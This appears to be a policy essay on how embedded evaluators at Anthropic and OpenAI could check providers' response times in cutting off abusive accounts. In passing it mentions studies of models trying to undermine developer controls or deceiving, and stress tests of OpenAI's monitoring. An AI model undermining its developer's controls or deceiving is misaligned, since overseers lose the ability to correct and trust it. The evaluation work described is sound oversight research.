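The Foundation Model Transparency Index can only embarrass companies into disclosure. Earlier editions scored developers on whether they explained how they enforce their usage policies and whether users could appeal, but not on how long enforcement took. The index gives points for disclosing specific facts. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for instance, one point is for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. A point for publishing the time to cut-off would fit this format. A company would earn the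 same point for publishing a median of six weeks as for a median of one hour, but that is acceptable as a start because readers could compare the figures themselves.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could in principle verify response times. An evaluator with access to the logs could pick 200 closed cases at random, find the first abusive request in each, and compare the response times with the published figures. At an hour per case, this would take one person about five weeks.

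Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Those redactions can be extensive. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. METR had the right to tell readers this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Response times wouldn't help a rival build a better model, but Anthropic might withhold them for another reason, since its *An update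 on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions information that malicious actors could use.

METR's published assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is unrelated to banned accounts. The consulting firm Accenture's work is more relevant. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says it includes testing model safeguards, a term that, read broadly, might cover account enforcement. Accenture is less obviously independent than METR because it also helps businesses adopt AI, and because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

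OpenAI's programme is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which excludes customers' accounts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

The assessors' descriptions confirm this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and METR is looking for bad behaviour in a large training run. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, so the company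 has accepted a test of its detection before. A blind test with planted customer accounts would apply the same idea to abuse by people.

Even with a wider scope, the access rules would make some intervals hard to check. Logs show when abuse began and ended, but to learn why a decision took ten days, an evaluator needs to talk to staff and read their messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

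Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Agreeing on the metrics in advance would leave less to argue about, since a company would already know which numbers the evaluators would publish. It would also help readers compare providers. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results difficult to compare.

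Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government that helped fund them could ask that their work cover account enforcement at every provider.
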